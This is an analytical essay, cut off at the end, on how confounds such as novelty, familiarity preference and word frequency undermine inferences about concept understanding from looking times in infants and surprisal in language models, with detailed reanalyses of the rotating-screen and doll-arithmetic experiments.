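# Confounds in inferring concept understanding from differences in response

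## From a difference in response to a claim about a concept

A differential response is a measured difference in how a system reacts to two items that an experimenter has chosen to differ in one respect. Developmental psychologists rely on these responses because infants cannot answer questions. AI researchers have adopted the practice because a model's fluent answers may only reproduce its training text. When an infant looks longer at one event than at another, or a model gives one sentence a lower probability than another, the researcher concludes that the infant or the model understands something, such as that solid objects block each other. This conclusion is unsafe whenever the two items also differ in a second respect, because either difference could have caused the result. The second difference is called a confound.

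A dog runs to the front door when its owner's car pulls up but stays on its rug when the neighbour's car does. The owner says that the dog knows who is coming. The owner may be right, but he always arrives in the same car, and the sound of its engine would bring the dog to the door even if it had no idea who was driving. Having the owner come home in the neighbour's car would do much to settle the question, which watching for another hundred evenings would not.

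### The steps of the inference

The argument from a measured difference to a concept runs through five claims, each stronger than the one before it.

1. The system responds differently to A and B.
2. It discriminates A from B.
3. It discriminates them by property P.
4. It has an expectation about P.
5. It has the concept.

Showing that a subject discriminates between two stimuli requires little more than repeated trials and control of the order of presentation. An infant may look longer at whatever comes first, so experimenters vary the order and test a group. An AI model nearly always produces different numbers for two different inputs, so a difference counts only if it goes in the same direction across many pairs.

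To show that the system discriminates *by P*, a researcher has to vary the other features that separate A from B and show that they do not account for the difference. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a review of the main looking-time method, describes a good example. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues showed 9-month-olds a person handing out two items to two identical penguin puppets, either one each or both to the same puppet. The infants looked longer at the unequal division, but that scene was also lopsided, which may have caught their attention by itself. The experimenters therefore repeated the test with puppets that neither moved nor talked, and infants looked equally at both outcomes. This control left open a simpler explanation, that infants expect similar individuals to *have* similar numbers of things, regardless of who handed them out.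 But when the person only lifted covers off items already in front of the puppets, infants again looked equally at both outcomes. Boredom explains the result with the inert puppets better than the result with the covers, because a lifeless puppet might reduce attention to everything in the scene, whereas the puppets in the covers version were as lively as in the original test.

A subject that has an expectation, and not just sensitivity to P, should respond to an outcome when earlier information rules it out but not when earlier information allows it. Margoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Kotovsky and Baillargeon in which 11-month-olds watched a cylinder roll down a ramp and hit a toy bug. Some infants first saw a medium cylinder push the bug halfway along its track. These infants then looked longer when a small cylinder pushed the bug to the end than when a large one did. Other infants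 first saw the medium cylinder push the bug all the way, and they looked equally at the two events. Both groups saw the same test events, so the look of those events alone can't explain why only one group responded differently to them.

### What having a concept requires

The last claim depends on what a concept is, which philosophers disagree about. On the abilities view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) presents it, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. The more common view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, an internal symbol from which thoughts are built. Fodor's *Having Concepts* rejects the abilities view, arguing that to have the concept of a C is to be able to think about Cs "as such", and that no skill at sorting and inferring is enough for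 this. If Fodor is right, behaviour can be evidence of a concept, but having the concept never consists in behaving a certain way. Even on the abilities view, which is the most favourable to experimenters, having a concept requires inference as well as discrimination.

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, show that being able to discriminate a kind of thing does not require having a concept of it. Herrnstein and colleagues had trained pigeons to peck differently at photographs with and without trees, including hard cases, such as distant trees, and near misses, such as a stick of celery. The birds succeeded, and many writers took this as proof that pigeons have the concept of a tree. Allen and Hauser compare the birds to a person who has learned to sort distributors (the part of an older car engine that routes current to the spark plugs) from other engine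 parts by their shape. Nobody would credit that person with the concept of a distributor. Someone who knows what distributors do can accept one of an unfamiliar shape and may reject a lookalike that does not do the job. In Allen and Hauser's terms, the person who sorts by shape recognises distributors without recognising them *as* distributors.

Without any training, English speakers hear a sharp boundary between /r/ and /l/. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing /r/ does not require a representation of /r/ that the listener could use in deliberate thought. The same entry reports that many theorists also require concepts to recombine freely with one another. *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) proposes a test that goes beyond sorting and needs no language, which is to look for signs that an animal monitors its own sorting errors. The argument is that only a representation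 of the category could explain how the animal notices a mistake.

A workable definition for experiments doesn't have to settle most of this. Concept understanding is the ability to sort cases by the property that defines a concept, even when their surface features change, and to use that sorting in prediction or inference. The distributor-sorter meets neither condition.

### Looking time, surprisal and prediction error

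Looking time is the number of seconds an infant looks at a display before looking away. In habituation, an experimenter repeats one event until the infant's looking time falls to a set level, then alternates that event with a new one. Longer looking at the new event shows that the infant can tell the two apart. The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation in the 1980s with an experiment on a rotating screen. It compares infants' responses to two similar events, one that violates an expectation they are thought to have and one that is consistent with it.

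Researchers call the extra looking "surprise", which by convention means only that the infant has detected a violation. Infants rarely make a surprised face at an impossible event; according to Margoni and colleagues, they more often go still or sober. The same authors warn that the method gives a yes-or-no answer, so a six-second difference in one task does not show that the violation was twice as surprising as one that produced a three-second difference in another.

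For language models the usual measure is surprisal. A model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far, and the surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit means half the probability. A word with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of about 5.64 bits. A word with probability 0.005 is a quarter as likely, so its surprisal is 2 bits higher, about 7.64. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its words. Many studies instead report log-probability, which is surprisal with the sign reversed. Researchers often measure surprisal on minimal pairs, which are two sentences or videos that differ only in the property under test.

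Models that predict video yield a prediction error, the distance between what the model predicted and what it then observed. One version is the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) observe in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* that this version penalises mistakes about large objects more than mistakes about small ones. They instead used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They computed it between the model's internal estimates of the scene before and after a frame arrived, and treated the result as psychologists treat looking time.

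Researchers can calculate a model's surprisal directly from its predictions, but they have to infer an infant's surprise from its looking, and infants look at things for many reasons. This gives AI researchers an advantage at the start of the argument but helps them little later on, because surprisal measures exactly how improbable an item was under the model without showing which feature of the item made it improbable.

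### Rival explanations

In infant studies, the obvious rival explanation is perceptual novelty, which is how much an event differs in appearance or motion from what the infant saw before, whether or not the event is possible. Familiarity preference has the opposite effect. Infants tend to look longer at something they have seen but not yet fully taken in, and how long they need depends on age. Margoni and colleagues cite work by Rose and colleagues in which 3.5-month-olds preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30, while 6.5-month-olds showed the same preferences after 5 and 15 seconds. A single result is therefore hard to interpret, since a critic can invoke familiarity if infants look longer at the old display and novelty if they look longer at the new one. Either objection has force only if there is a reason independent of the result, such as the length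 of exposure, to expect that preference.

A lopsided arrangement or a busier motion can hold attention the first time someone sees it, because it is more salient or complex. Dropping the habituation trials removes novelty relative to those trials, but it doesn't rule out salience or complexity as an explanation.

Word frequency can create a similar confound in text models. Suppose one word in a minimal pair is a quarter as common as the other in ordinary text. A model that had learned only how often each word occurs would give the rarer word 2 bits more surprisal in every sentence, sensible or absurd. This would produce the whole gap in the example above without any use of context. Format can also confound the comparison. A longer sentence usually has a higher total surprisal because it has more terms to sum, and an unusual layout or punctuation mark can shift the probabilities of everything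 after it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) traces such alternative explanations to input, training and measurement, and asks researchers to rule them out before interpreting a model's behaviour as a human-like process. One of its examples is a chatbot that keeps betting because its instructions hinted at hidden patterns.

Anomaly detection is harder to rule out. A system may detect that something is unusual without detecting what, and a violation of a physical or grammatical rule is nearly always unusual. To exclude this explanation, a researcher needs a response that depends on which rule was violated. In a study that Margoni and colleagues describe, Stahl and Feigenson let 11-month-olds handle an object that had apparently passed through an obstacle or hung in mid-air. Infants who had seen it pass through the obstacle were more likely to bang it,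 and those who had seen it hang were more likely to drop it. Anomaly detection alone would not predict this match between the violation and the infants' actions.

### When both hypotheses predict the result

The reason a confounded result is weak evidence can be put exactly. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(result | concept) ÷ P(result | rival)

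The odds after the experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the result is 90% likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Clever Hans, a horse that was a sensation in Germany in 1904, tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. He could do so even when his trainer was away, which persuaded an official inquiry that he was genuine. But the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story to argue for more control experiments in AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote.

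To use invented numbers, a horse that can add and a horse that reads faces might each answer correctly 90% of the time when the questioner knows the sum, so a correct answer favours neither explanation. If the questioner doesn't know the sum, the adding horse is still correct 90% of the time, but the face-reader perhaps 10%. A single wrong answer then favours face-reading by nine to one, because its probability is 0.9 for the face-reader and 0.1 for the adding horse.

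More data of this kind do not help distinguish the concept hypothesis from the novelty hypothesis. A very small p-value in a significance test on looking times indicates that the difference is probably not due to chance, but both hypotheses already predicted a real difference. Testing a thousand infants would establish that difference beyond doubt, but the likelihood ratio between the hypotheses would still be 1.

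Prior plausibility still matters, and defenders of infant research rely on it. Critics complain that dozens of low-level explanations can fit any looking-time result. Margoni and colleagues reply that many of these explanations require far-fetched assumptions about how infants watch a scene. That is a fair reason to consider an explanation unlikely before testing it, but it doesn't replace the test. Baillargeon, one of the three authors, also helped create the method being criticized.

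### Crossing the property with the confound

A crossed design varies the tested property and the suspected confound independently, so that their effects can be measured separately. The dog would be tested with each driver in each car. An infant study of a physical law would show events that obey the law and events that violate it, each in a familiar-looking and a novel-looking version. The looking times below are invented.

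| | Lawful event | Violating event |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | 8 s | 8 s |
| Novel appearance | 12 s | 12 s |

An experimenter who ran only the familiar lawful event and the novel violating one would find 8 seconds for the first and 12 for the second, and might report the 4-second difference as "surprise" at the violation. The full table shows that the difference is entirely due to novelty, since novelty adds 4 seconds in both columns and the violation adds nothing in either row.

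Evidence for a violation effect would have to come from differences within the rows. If the violating events drew 11 seconds in the familiar version and 15 in the novel one, while the lawful events still drew 8 and 12, the violation would add 3 seconds in both versions. The two-condition experiment would then have shown a difference of 7 seconds, and attributing all of it to the violation would make the violation's effect seem more than twice as large as it is.

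The effect of the violation may differ between rows. If the violating events drew 8 seconds of looking when familiar and 16 when novel, the violation would add nothing in the familiar row and 4 seconds in the novel row. This is an interaction, and the average effect of 2 seconds describes neither row. Infants might notice the violation only when novelty has already caught their attention, or the novel violating clip might be odd in some other way. The table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Some interactions also depend on the unit of measurement. If a violation lengthens looking by half, from 8 to 12 seconds in one row and from 12 to 18 in the other, its effect differs between the rows in seconds but is the same as a ratio.

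Crossing violation with familiarity also doesn't remove a confound that nobody thought to vary. If every violating clip, familiar or novel, happened to end on a more cluttered scene, clutter would produce a 3-second effect in both rows. And restaging the events to cross the two factors can introduce new differences. In the experiments on social preference that Mitchell recounts, Hamlin and colleagues (2007) found that infants reached for a puppet that had helped a climber up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top after being helped but never bounced after being hindered. They put the bounce after helping, after hindering or after both. Infants chose the puppet whose scene had the bounce, and split evenly when both scenes had one. Hamlin answered in 2015 that subtle changes in the restaged scenes might have stopped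 infants from seeing that the climber had a goal, and so from recognising any helping. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

The number of conditions also limits what a study can control for. Crossing one tested property with six possible confounds, at two levels each, takes 2⁷ = 128 conditions. Infants tire quickly, and Margoni and colleagues advise against showing one infant more than two different test events, so infant researchers have to choose the few confounds they take most seriously. A model can be tested on many more events without fatigue. Piloto and colleagues could score theirs on 8,000 pairs of test videos, so a missing control is much harder to excuse in a model study.

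## Two infant experiments: the rotating screen and the hidden dolls

Piaget concluded that babies younger than about nine months lack object permanence, the knowledge that objects go on existing when they are out of sight. When he covered a toy with a cloth, the babies did not try to get it back, although they could both lift a cloth and grasp a toy. But recovering the toy takes two actions in sequence, and babies only begin to combine actions in this way at around nine months, so they might have known where the toy was but been unable to retrieve it.

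Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, wanted a test that required no reaching. Bower had found that 7-week-olds react differently when an object gradually slides behind something than when it dissolves or implodes. Baillargeon and colleagues objected that babies often see things pass behind one another but rarely, if ever, see anything dissolve, so they may simply have been reacting to an unfamiliar kind of disappearance. Fifteen years later, critics raised a similar objection to Baillargeon and colleagues' own experiment.

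### The rotating screen

A wooden screen lay flat on the floor of a small stage, hinged so that it could rise away from the infant like a drawbridge. In the habituation event, the screen swung 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back, with nothing standing behind it. The 21 infants, whose average age was 5 months and 12 days, watched this until their looking time had fallen by half, which took about seven trials.

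The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two test events. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, straight through the place where the box had been, and on its return the box was standing there intact. (A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box produced the illusion.)

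The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). Critics later reported the looking times as about 25 seconds for the impossible event and 14 for the possible one. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that 5-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

They had good reason to think novelty could not explain this. The impossible event repeated the 180-degree swing that the infants had just watched until it bored them, while the possible event showed a new 120-degree swing. The box was equally new in both events. An infant who attended only to the screen should therefore have looked longer at the possible event, but the infants looked longer at the impossible one.

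This left the possibility that a bigger swing is more interesting to watch. Another 22 infants saw the same two rotations with the box off to one side, where neither was impossible, and showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). Infants who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it, but only in the first of three pairs of trials.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger babies and a cleaner control. Twelve infants of about four and a half months saw the two events with the box and looked for 29.2 seconds at the impossible one and 17.7 at the possible one. Another twelve saw the same rotations without the box and looked for 15.1 seconds at the long swing and 16.2 at the short one.

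Infants aged three and a half months showed no overall effect. Baillargeon then divided them by how quickly they had habituated. With the box present, the fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7, while the slow habituators looked at the impossible event for 23.5 seconds and the possible one for 27.7. A division made after seeing the data is suspect, but she got the same split when she tested 24 more infants with a Mr Potato Head in place of the box.

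### How a familiarity preference reverses the argument

The argument against novelty as an explanation assumes that infants who are not thinking about the box will prefer whatever is new. Hunter and Ames had argued that infants prefer the familiar until they have had enough exposure to it, and that this preference lasts longer in younger infants and with more complex displays. An infant who still prefers the familiar 180-degree swing will look longer at the impossible event, because it is the only test event with that swing. A preference for more motion would have the same result, because the screen moves 180 degrees in the impossible event and 120 in the other.

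Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, expressed the problem as a small model. Looking time starts from a general level L. If the screen's rotation differs from the one in habituation, add S, and if it is the same, subtract S. Do likewise with B for a change in whether the box is there. Add V if the event is impossible and subtract V if it is possible. A positive S means that infants prefer the new rotation, and a negative S that they prefer the familiar one. After habituation to the 180-degree swing without a box, the two test events come out as follows:

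possible event = L + S + B − V

impossible event = L − S + B + V

impossible − possible = 2V − 2S

If infants notice the violation and don't care about the rotation, V is positive, S is zero, and they look longer at the impossible event. If they don't realize anything is impossible but prefer the familiar rotation, V is zero, S is negative, and they also look longer at the impossible event. Comparing looking times for the possible and impossible events measures only V minus S.

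### The Event Set × Event Set design

As a remedy, Bogartz and his co-authors used a version of the crossed design called Event Set × Event Set. The researcher uses the same set of events for both habituation and testing, rather than habituating every infant to one event and testing on two others. An event that is familiar to one infant is then new to another, while whether the event is possible stays the same.

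They divided 36 infants, with an average age of 5 months and 19 days, into three groups of twelve. One group habituated to the 180-degree swing alone, one to the possible event and one to the impossible event. Every infant then saw those three events and a 120-degree swing without a box, once each. These were the average looking times in seconds that Bogartz and colleagues observed:

| Habituated to | 180° alone | 120° with box (possible) | 180° with box (impossible) | 120° alone |
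|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° alone | 11.04 | 18.71 | 13.89 | 14.21 |
| 120° with box | 20.35 | 10.39 | 18.86 | 16.44 |
| 180° with box | 13.33 | 17.60 | 12.09 | 20.11 |

The first row contains the original comparison, but the difference is in the opposite direction. Infants looked at the possible event for 18.71 seconds and the impossible one for 13.89, though this difference was not significant. In all three rows, infants looked least at the event they had habituated to and longest at the one where both the rotation and the box had changed. Adding V to a model that already contained S and B barely improved its fit (p = 0.92).

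The habituation stage provides a second check. One group saw the impossible event first, so if it surprised them, they might have taken longer to lose interest in it. They took 6.75 trials on average to habituate, compared with 7.58 for the group that watched the possible event.

A third result in the same paper is much weaker than it looks. The authors sorted the twelve infants in the first row into seven who preferred the new rotation and five who preferred the familiar one, and report that those five reproduced the 1985 finding. But they sorted the infants by how long each one looked at the 180-degree and 120-degree test events, which include the two events that the finding compares. Infants chosen because they looked longer at 180-degree swings will tend to look longer at the 180-degree swing with the box.

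Their second experiment avoids this circularity by controlling exposure directly. They gave 52 infants of about five and a half months either three or seven trials with one of the two rotations, without a box. After three trials, infants looked longer at whichever rotation they had seen. After seven, they looked longer at the other one, clearly if they had first seen 120 degrees but only slightly if they had first seen 180. Infants first shown the 180-degree rotation therefore looked longer at the impossible event after three trials and at the possible event after seven. A preference for motion cannot explain all of this, since infants who had seen three trials of the shorter rotation looked longer at that one.

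Two other laboratories published related results in the same issue of *Infancy*, and all the critics then described and defended their findings together in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* (Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues, 2000). Schilling's 4-month-olds preferred the familiar rotation after seven trials and the new one after twelve. Seven trials had been enough for infants six weeks older, which fits the claim that younger infants need more exposure before they switch to preferring novelty. Cashon and Cohen showed 8-month-olds computer animations for up to 20 trials. Infants who never met the habituation criterion tended to look longer at the impossible event, and fully habituated infants preferred novelty.

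In 1999, Rivera, Wakeley and Langer had instead tested infants without habituation. Their infants still looked longer at the impossible event. But when the box was removed, infants also looked longer at a 180-degree swing than at a 112-degree one, and Rivera and colleagues attributed the whole effect to a preference for motion. That preference appeared only in infants who saw the longer swing first. It also fits poorly with the habituation data in Bogartz's first experiment, where infants looked for almost the same total time at the 180-degree swing alone (244 seconds) and the 120-degree swing with the box (243 seconds).

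### Baillargeon's reply and the control without a box

Baillargeon answered the three papers in the same issue. By her critics' account, she argued that habituating infants to an impossible event may confuse them, that the animations may have had too little detail for infants to interpret, and that none of the three papers had replicated her procedure. She also said that the effect did not depend on habituation trials, and that one coherent explanation of many findings is better than a separate explanation for each. Bogartz and colleagues replied that if habituation is unnecessary, their own habituation trials count as test trials, and in those trials infants had not looked longer at the impossible event. They conceded that they had not tried to copy her procedure exactly.

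Another commentator, Munakata, raised what seems to me the more serious difficulty, which concerns the control condition. In the critics' own model, the difference between the long swing and the short one is −2S without a box, because neither rotation is then impossible. Subtracting this from the difference with the box leaves 2V, the effect of the violation alone. In Baillargeon's 1987 data, the difference was 11.5 seconds with the box and −1.1 without it, so the violation added 12.6 seconds. The same subtraction on the first row of the table above gives −4.82 − (−3.17), or −1.65 seconds.

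Baillargeon and her critics have different results as well as different interpretations. The box changes which rotation infants prefer in her data but not in theirs.

To explain the control results, the critics suggested that the box at the side may have distracted infants from the screen in 1985. This cannot apply to the 1987 control, which had no box. For 1987, they argued that habituation to the long swing would have cancelled any initial preference for it. But the infants who saw the box had gone through the same habituation and still preferred the long swing.

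A subtler objection is that the box was visible for a smaller share of the impossible event. In the 1985 experiment, it was in view for 2 seconds of each 12-second cycle in the impossible event and 2 seconds of each 8-second cycle in the possible one. Infants who wanted to look at the new box would have had to watch the impossible event 50% longer to see it for the same amount of time. This would also explain why the control showed no difference, since the box at the side was always visible. It explains the 1987 result much less well, because Baillargeon had slowed the possible event so that the box was in view for 2 seconds in 10 in the impossible event and 2 seconds in 9 in the possible one. Infants would then have had to watch the impossible event only about 10% longer, but they watched it 65% longer.

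The critics also noted that in 1987 infants looked longer at the 180-degree event only if they saw it first, and they inferred that half of the infants who saw the box had failed to show the effect. But the averages behind that claim combine infants who saw the box with infants who did not, so they can't show what happened in the box condition alone. The critics' statistical complaint is stronger. Baillargeon's tests treated repeated looks by the same infants as much more independent than they were, using 126 degrees of freedom in the error term where the critics count 22. This can make an effect appear more certain than it is, and each condition had only twelve infants.

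A familiarity account could still explain the 1987 control if adding a box made infants prefer the familiar rotation more strongly. This is plausible because a box makes the scene more complex, and Hunter and Ames hold that complexity prolongs the preference for the familiar. But the critics cite Cashon and Cohen's data, which show no such interaction between box and rotation, as support for their own view.

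The lengths of exposure don't line up perfectly either. The 1985 infants were nearly five and a half months old and had seen about seven trials, which in Bogartz's second experiment was enough to end the preference for the familiar swing. Baillargeon's slow habituators at three and a half months, who by the critics' reasoning had not finished with the long swing, should have looked longer at the impossible event, and they looked slightly longer at the possible one. (They had also spent more time watching during habituation, 255 seconds against 181 for the fast group, so a critic could argue that they had taken in more.)

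Even so, I think exposure is the better-supported explanation of which event infants prefer in this task. When researchers changed the amount of exposure, the preference changed too, and the design best able to detect a separate effect of impossibility found none. The 1987 control result remains unexplained, and testing whether it holds up would take a larger study using Baillargeon's own procedure, with and without the box. Until then, the rotating screen is weak evidence for object permanence, though it provides no evidence that infants lack it.

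Meltzoff and Moore pointed out that even a real effect of the violation would not have shown that infants believed the box still existed while the screen hid it. Infants might look longer because they remember seeing a box in a place that later appears empty.

### Tests without habituation, and a rolling ball

Experiments that show infants only the test events remove any preference built up during habituation. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner reported in 2004 that infants responded to impossible events without familiarisation trials. This answers Bogartz's objection better than it answers Rivera's, because infants can prefer one event for its motion or appearance the first time they see it.

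Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2021), in *Eye tracking provides no evidence that young infants understand path obstruction*, tested infants' understanding of solidity with a different event. A ball rolled behind a screen, and when the screen came down the ball was resting against an end wall. The experimenter then placed a second wall in the ball's path and rolled it again. Seeing the ball at the end wall was now impossible but familiar, while seeing it against the new wall was possible but new. The rotating screen experiment had the same confound. Spelke and others had reported in 1992 that infants of two and a half months looked longer at the impossible outcome.

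Nineteen 4-month-olds looked at the impossible outcome for 6.95 seconds and at the possible one for 5.48 seconds, a difference that was not significant. Eye tracking also showed no reliable difference in how long they looked at the ball itself. In a second experiment, 28 infants first habituated to the original event, and the screen then came down to reveal a ball in each position. They looked longer at the ball in the possible position. Because that position was also the new one, infants could have noticed the violation and still found the new position more interesting. A longer look at the impossible ball would have been strong evidence that they had noticed the violation.

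### The hidden dolls

Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment tested whether 5-month-olds can keep count of several hidden objects. She acted out 1 + 1 and 2 − 1 with dolls on a puppet stage. In the addition condition, infants saw one doll. A screen hid it, then a hand placed a second doll behind the screen and came out empty. In the subtraction condition, they saw two dolls, a screen hid both, and a hand reached in and took one away. In both conditions, the screen then came down to reveal either one doll or two.

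Infants looked longer at the wrong answer in both conditions, and Wynn concluded that the ability to do simple arithmetic is innate. Testing both addition and subtraction let her rule out a simple preference for more dolls. Infants with that preference would have looked longer at two dolls in both conditions, but Wynn's infants looked longer at one doll after the addition. In both conditions, however, the wrong answer was also the number of dolls the infants had seen at the start.

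| | Seen before the screen went up | Possible outcome | Impossible outcome | Familiar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | one doll | two dolls | one doll | one doll |
| 2 − 1 | two dolls | one doll | two dolls | two dolls |

The impossible outcome is always the scene the infant saw just before the screen hid the dolls. As with the rotating screen, an infant who had not yet taken in that first scene might look longer when it reappears, without doing any arithmetic.

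In 2002, Cohen and Marks tried to separate the two explanations by revealing zero, one, two or three objects. Three is a wrong answer to 1 + 1 and also an unfamiliar sight, so an infant who can add should look at it for a long time, and an infant who prefers the familiar should not. They concluded that infants respond to familiarity. Carey replied that four possible outcomes may have overloaded the infants. Wynn added that three of the four outcomes were now impossible, so infants could have learned "to expect the unexpected". Both replies are plausible, but they make the arithmetic claim harder to test, because any experiment that adds wrong answers is open to the same objections.

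Moore and Cocas, in *Perception Precedes Computation* (2006), kept Wynn's two outcomes and changed only how familiar the first scene was. They began with a replication that used flashing checkerboards on a computer screen instead of dolls. Their score was the time spent looking at one object minus the time spent looking at two. It averaged +0.95 seconds after addition and −0.99 after subtraction across 62 infants, the pattern Wynn would predict. The difference was significant on the one-tailed test Wynn had used, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not on an ordinary two-tailed test. They excluded another 75 infants, most of them for fussing or not watching properly.

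In the second experiment, 89 infants could look at the first scene until they lost interest, and then a curtain came down and the sum began. The arithmetic was unchanged, but if the original effect came from a preference for a half-learned scene, it should now reverse, because the infants had already lost interest in that scene. The scores did reverse, to −1.32 after addition and +0.26 after subtraction, but the reversal was not statistically significant.

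Moore and Cocas attribute the weak result to a difference between girls and boys. Relative to their preferences at the start of the session, girls shifted in the direction Wynn predicts and boys in the direction that familiarity predicts. I doubt that this difference means much. Before seeing any sum, the girls assigned to addition looked 2.75 seconds longer at two objects, and those assigned to subtraction looked 2.75 seconds longer at one, which Moore and Cocas themselves consider a chance imbalance. Preferences that are extreme by chance tend to move back towards the middle, and for these girls that meant shifting in the direction Wynn predicts, as if they had done the arithmetic. On the test trials alone, the girls' scores were −1.36 after addition and +0.63 after subtraction, so on average they too looked slightly longer at the correct answers.

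The experiment also cannot rule out that infants respond to both familiarity and the correctness of the answer. Moore and Cocas reason that familiarity should make no difference to an infant who is computing the sum. But an infant might find a wrong answer surprising and a familiar scene boring, and the two effects would then partly cancel. Clearfield and Westfahl had already found that prior exposure can override any response to the sum. They showed infants one or two still dolls eight times before a 1 + 1 event. Infants who had seen one doll then looked longer at two, the right answer, and those who had seen two looked longer at one.

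### Removing the sum and keeping the timing

It remained unclear whether the very short first view in Wynn's procedure produces a familiarity preference. Slater, Bremner and colleagues (2010) measured this in *The role of perceptual and cognitive processes in addition–subtraction studies*. They first repeated Wynn's experiment with 32 infants, using toy men. The infants looked at the possible outcome for 7.77 seconds and the impossible one for 10.94, and 26 of the 32 looked longer at the latter.

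They then ran a version with the same timing but no arithmetic. Another 32 infants saw one or two toys, which a screen then hid. A visibly empty hand went behind the screen and came out empty, and the screen came down to reveal one or two toys. The infants looked longer when the number of toys had changed, for 9.58 seconds against 7.73 when it had not. If a first view of 5 to 9 seconds creates a preference for the familiar, they should have looked longer at the number they had just seen.

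Slater and colleagues describe this as a preference for novelty, and conclude that familiarity cannot easily explain Wynn's result. There is another way to read their numbers. When a hand goes in empty and comes out empty, the number of toys should stay the same, so in their second experiment the new number was also the impossible one. The two experiments together therefore amount to a crossed design:

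| | Same number as at the start | Different number |
|---|---|---|
| Toy added or removed | impossible, 10.94 s | possible, 7.77 s |
| Empty hand | possible, 7.73 s | impossible, 9.58 s |

Infants looked at impossible outcomes for 10.26 seconds on average and at possible ones for 7.75, a difference of about 2.5 seconds. They looked at familiar numbers for 9.34 seconds and at new ones for 8.68, a difference of less than one second. We would expect this pattern if infants keep track of what is behind the screen, but not if they simply prefer the familiar or the new. The comparison is between separate groups of infants, so it is less secure than a single experiment would be. A critic could also argue that a toy moving behind the screen is a more complex event than an empty hand, and that the extra complexity revived a preference for the familiar.

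Other attempts to repeat Wynn's finding have had mixed results. Moore and Cocas report that Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated it in 1995 and Uller and others in 1999, but that Wakeley, Rivera and Langer failed to in 2000. Koechlin, Dehaene and Mehler put the objects on a moving stage and found a significant effect only for subtraction. In subtraction, the impossible outcome also has more objects to look at, so that result alone is poor evidence that infants can do arithmetic.

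Tracking of hidden objects is therefore a better-supported explanation of Wynn's results than a familiarity preference. But this does not show that infants do arithmetic. Because the only outcomes were one or two toys, Slater and colleagues could not rule out a much simpler expectation, that the scene will look different if a toy has been added or removed and the same if not. They also could not separate the effect of number from that of amount, because two toys have more surface area and a longer total outline than one.

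In a 2004 experiment by Kobayashi and others, 5-month-olds saw events that combined an object with one or two tones, and then looked longer at displays with the wrong number of objects. A tone has no surface or outline, so visible amount probably doesn't explain the result. Moore and Cocas accept that the result would offer some support for simple computation in infants if someone replicates it.

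## Separating visual novelty from violated expectation across infant studies

Thousands of studies have used the violation-of-expectation method, so a confound in the rotating-screen experiment or in Wynn's doll experiment need not affect the rest. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can test whether infants generally look longer at unexpected events and whether the extra looking resembles a response to novelty. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 studies, covering 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months.

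All the studies tested expectations about solid objects or about agents pursuing goals. In each one, infants saw one event repeatedly, then an expected and an unexpected event that both looked different from it. In one task, a character jumps over a barrier to reach a goal. The barrier then changes, and the character either takes a new path suited to the change or repeats the old jump, which is now inefficient. The oldest paper in the sample dates from 2005, and the sample includes neither the rotating screen experiment nor Wynn's experiment with dolls.

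### Two subtractions

Kunin and colleagues calculated two effects from the same three trials:

violation effect = first unexpected event − first expected event

novelty effect = first expected event − last habituation trial

The expected event looks new but doesn't violate any expectation, so if infants look at it longer, they should be responding to its appearance. Half of the studies habituated infants, and the other half showed every infant the same number of "familiarization" trials.

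| | Violation effect | Novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 2.13 s | 1.70 s |
| Standardized mean difference | 0.290 | 0.239 |
| Studies with a positive effect | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| Habituation compared with familiarization | 0.20 s larger (not significant) | 4.57 s larger |
| Each standard deviation of age | 1.32 s smaller | 0.45 s larger (not significant) |

Infants looked about 25% longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, which is the effect of violated expectation. They looked about 23% longer at the expected event than at the last habituation trial, which is the effect of visual novelty. A ratio of looking times fit both effects better than a fixed difference in seconds. The two effects also did not differ significantly in standardized mean difference, which divides the difference in seconds by the spread of looking times so that studies with long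 and short looks can be compared.

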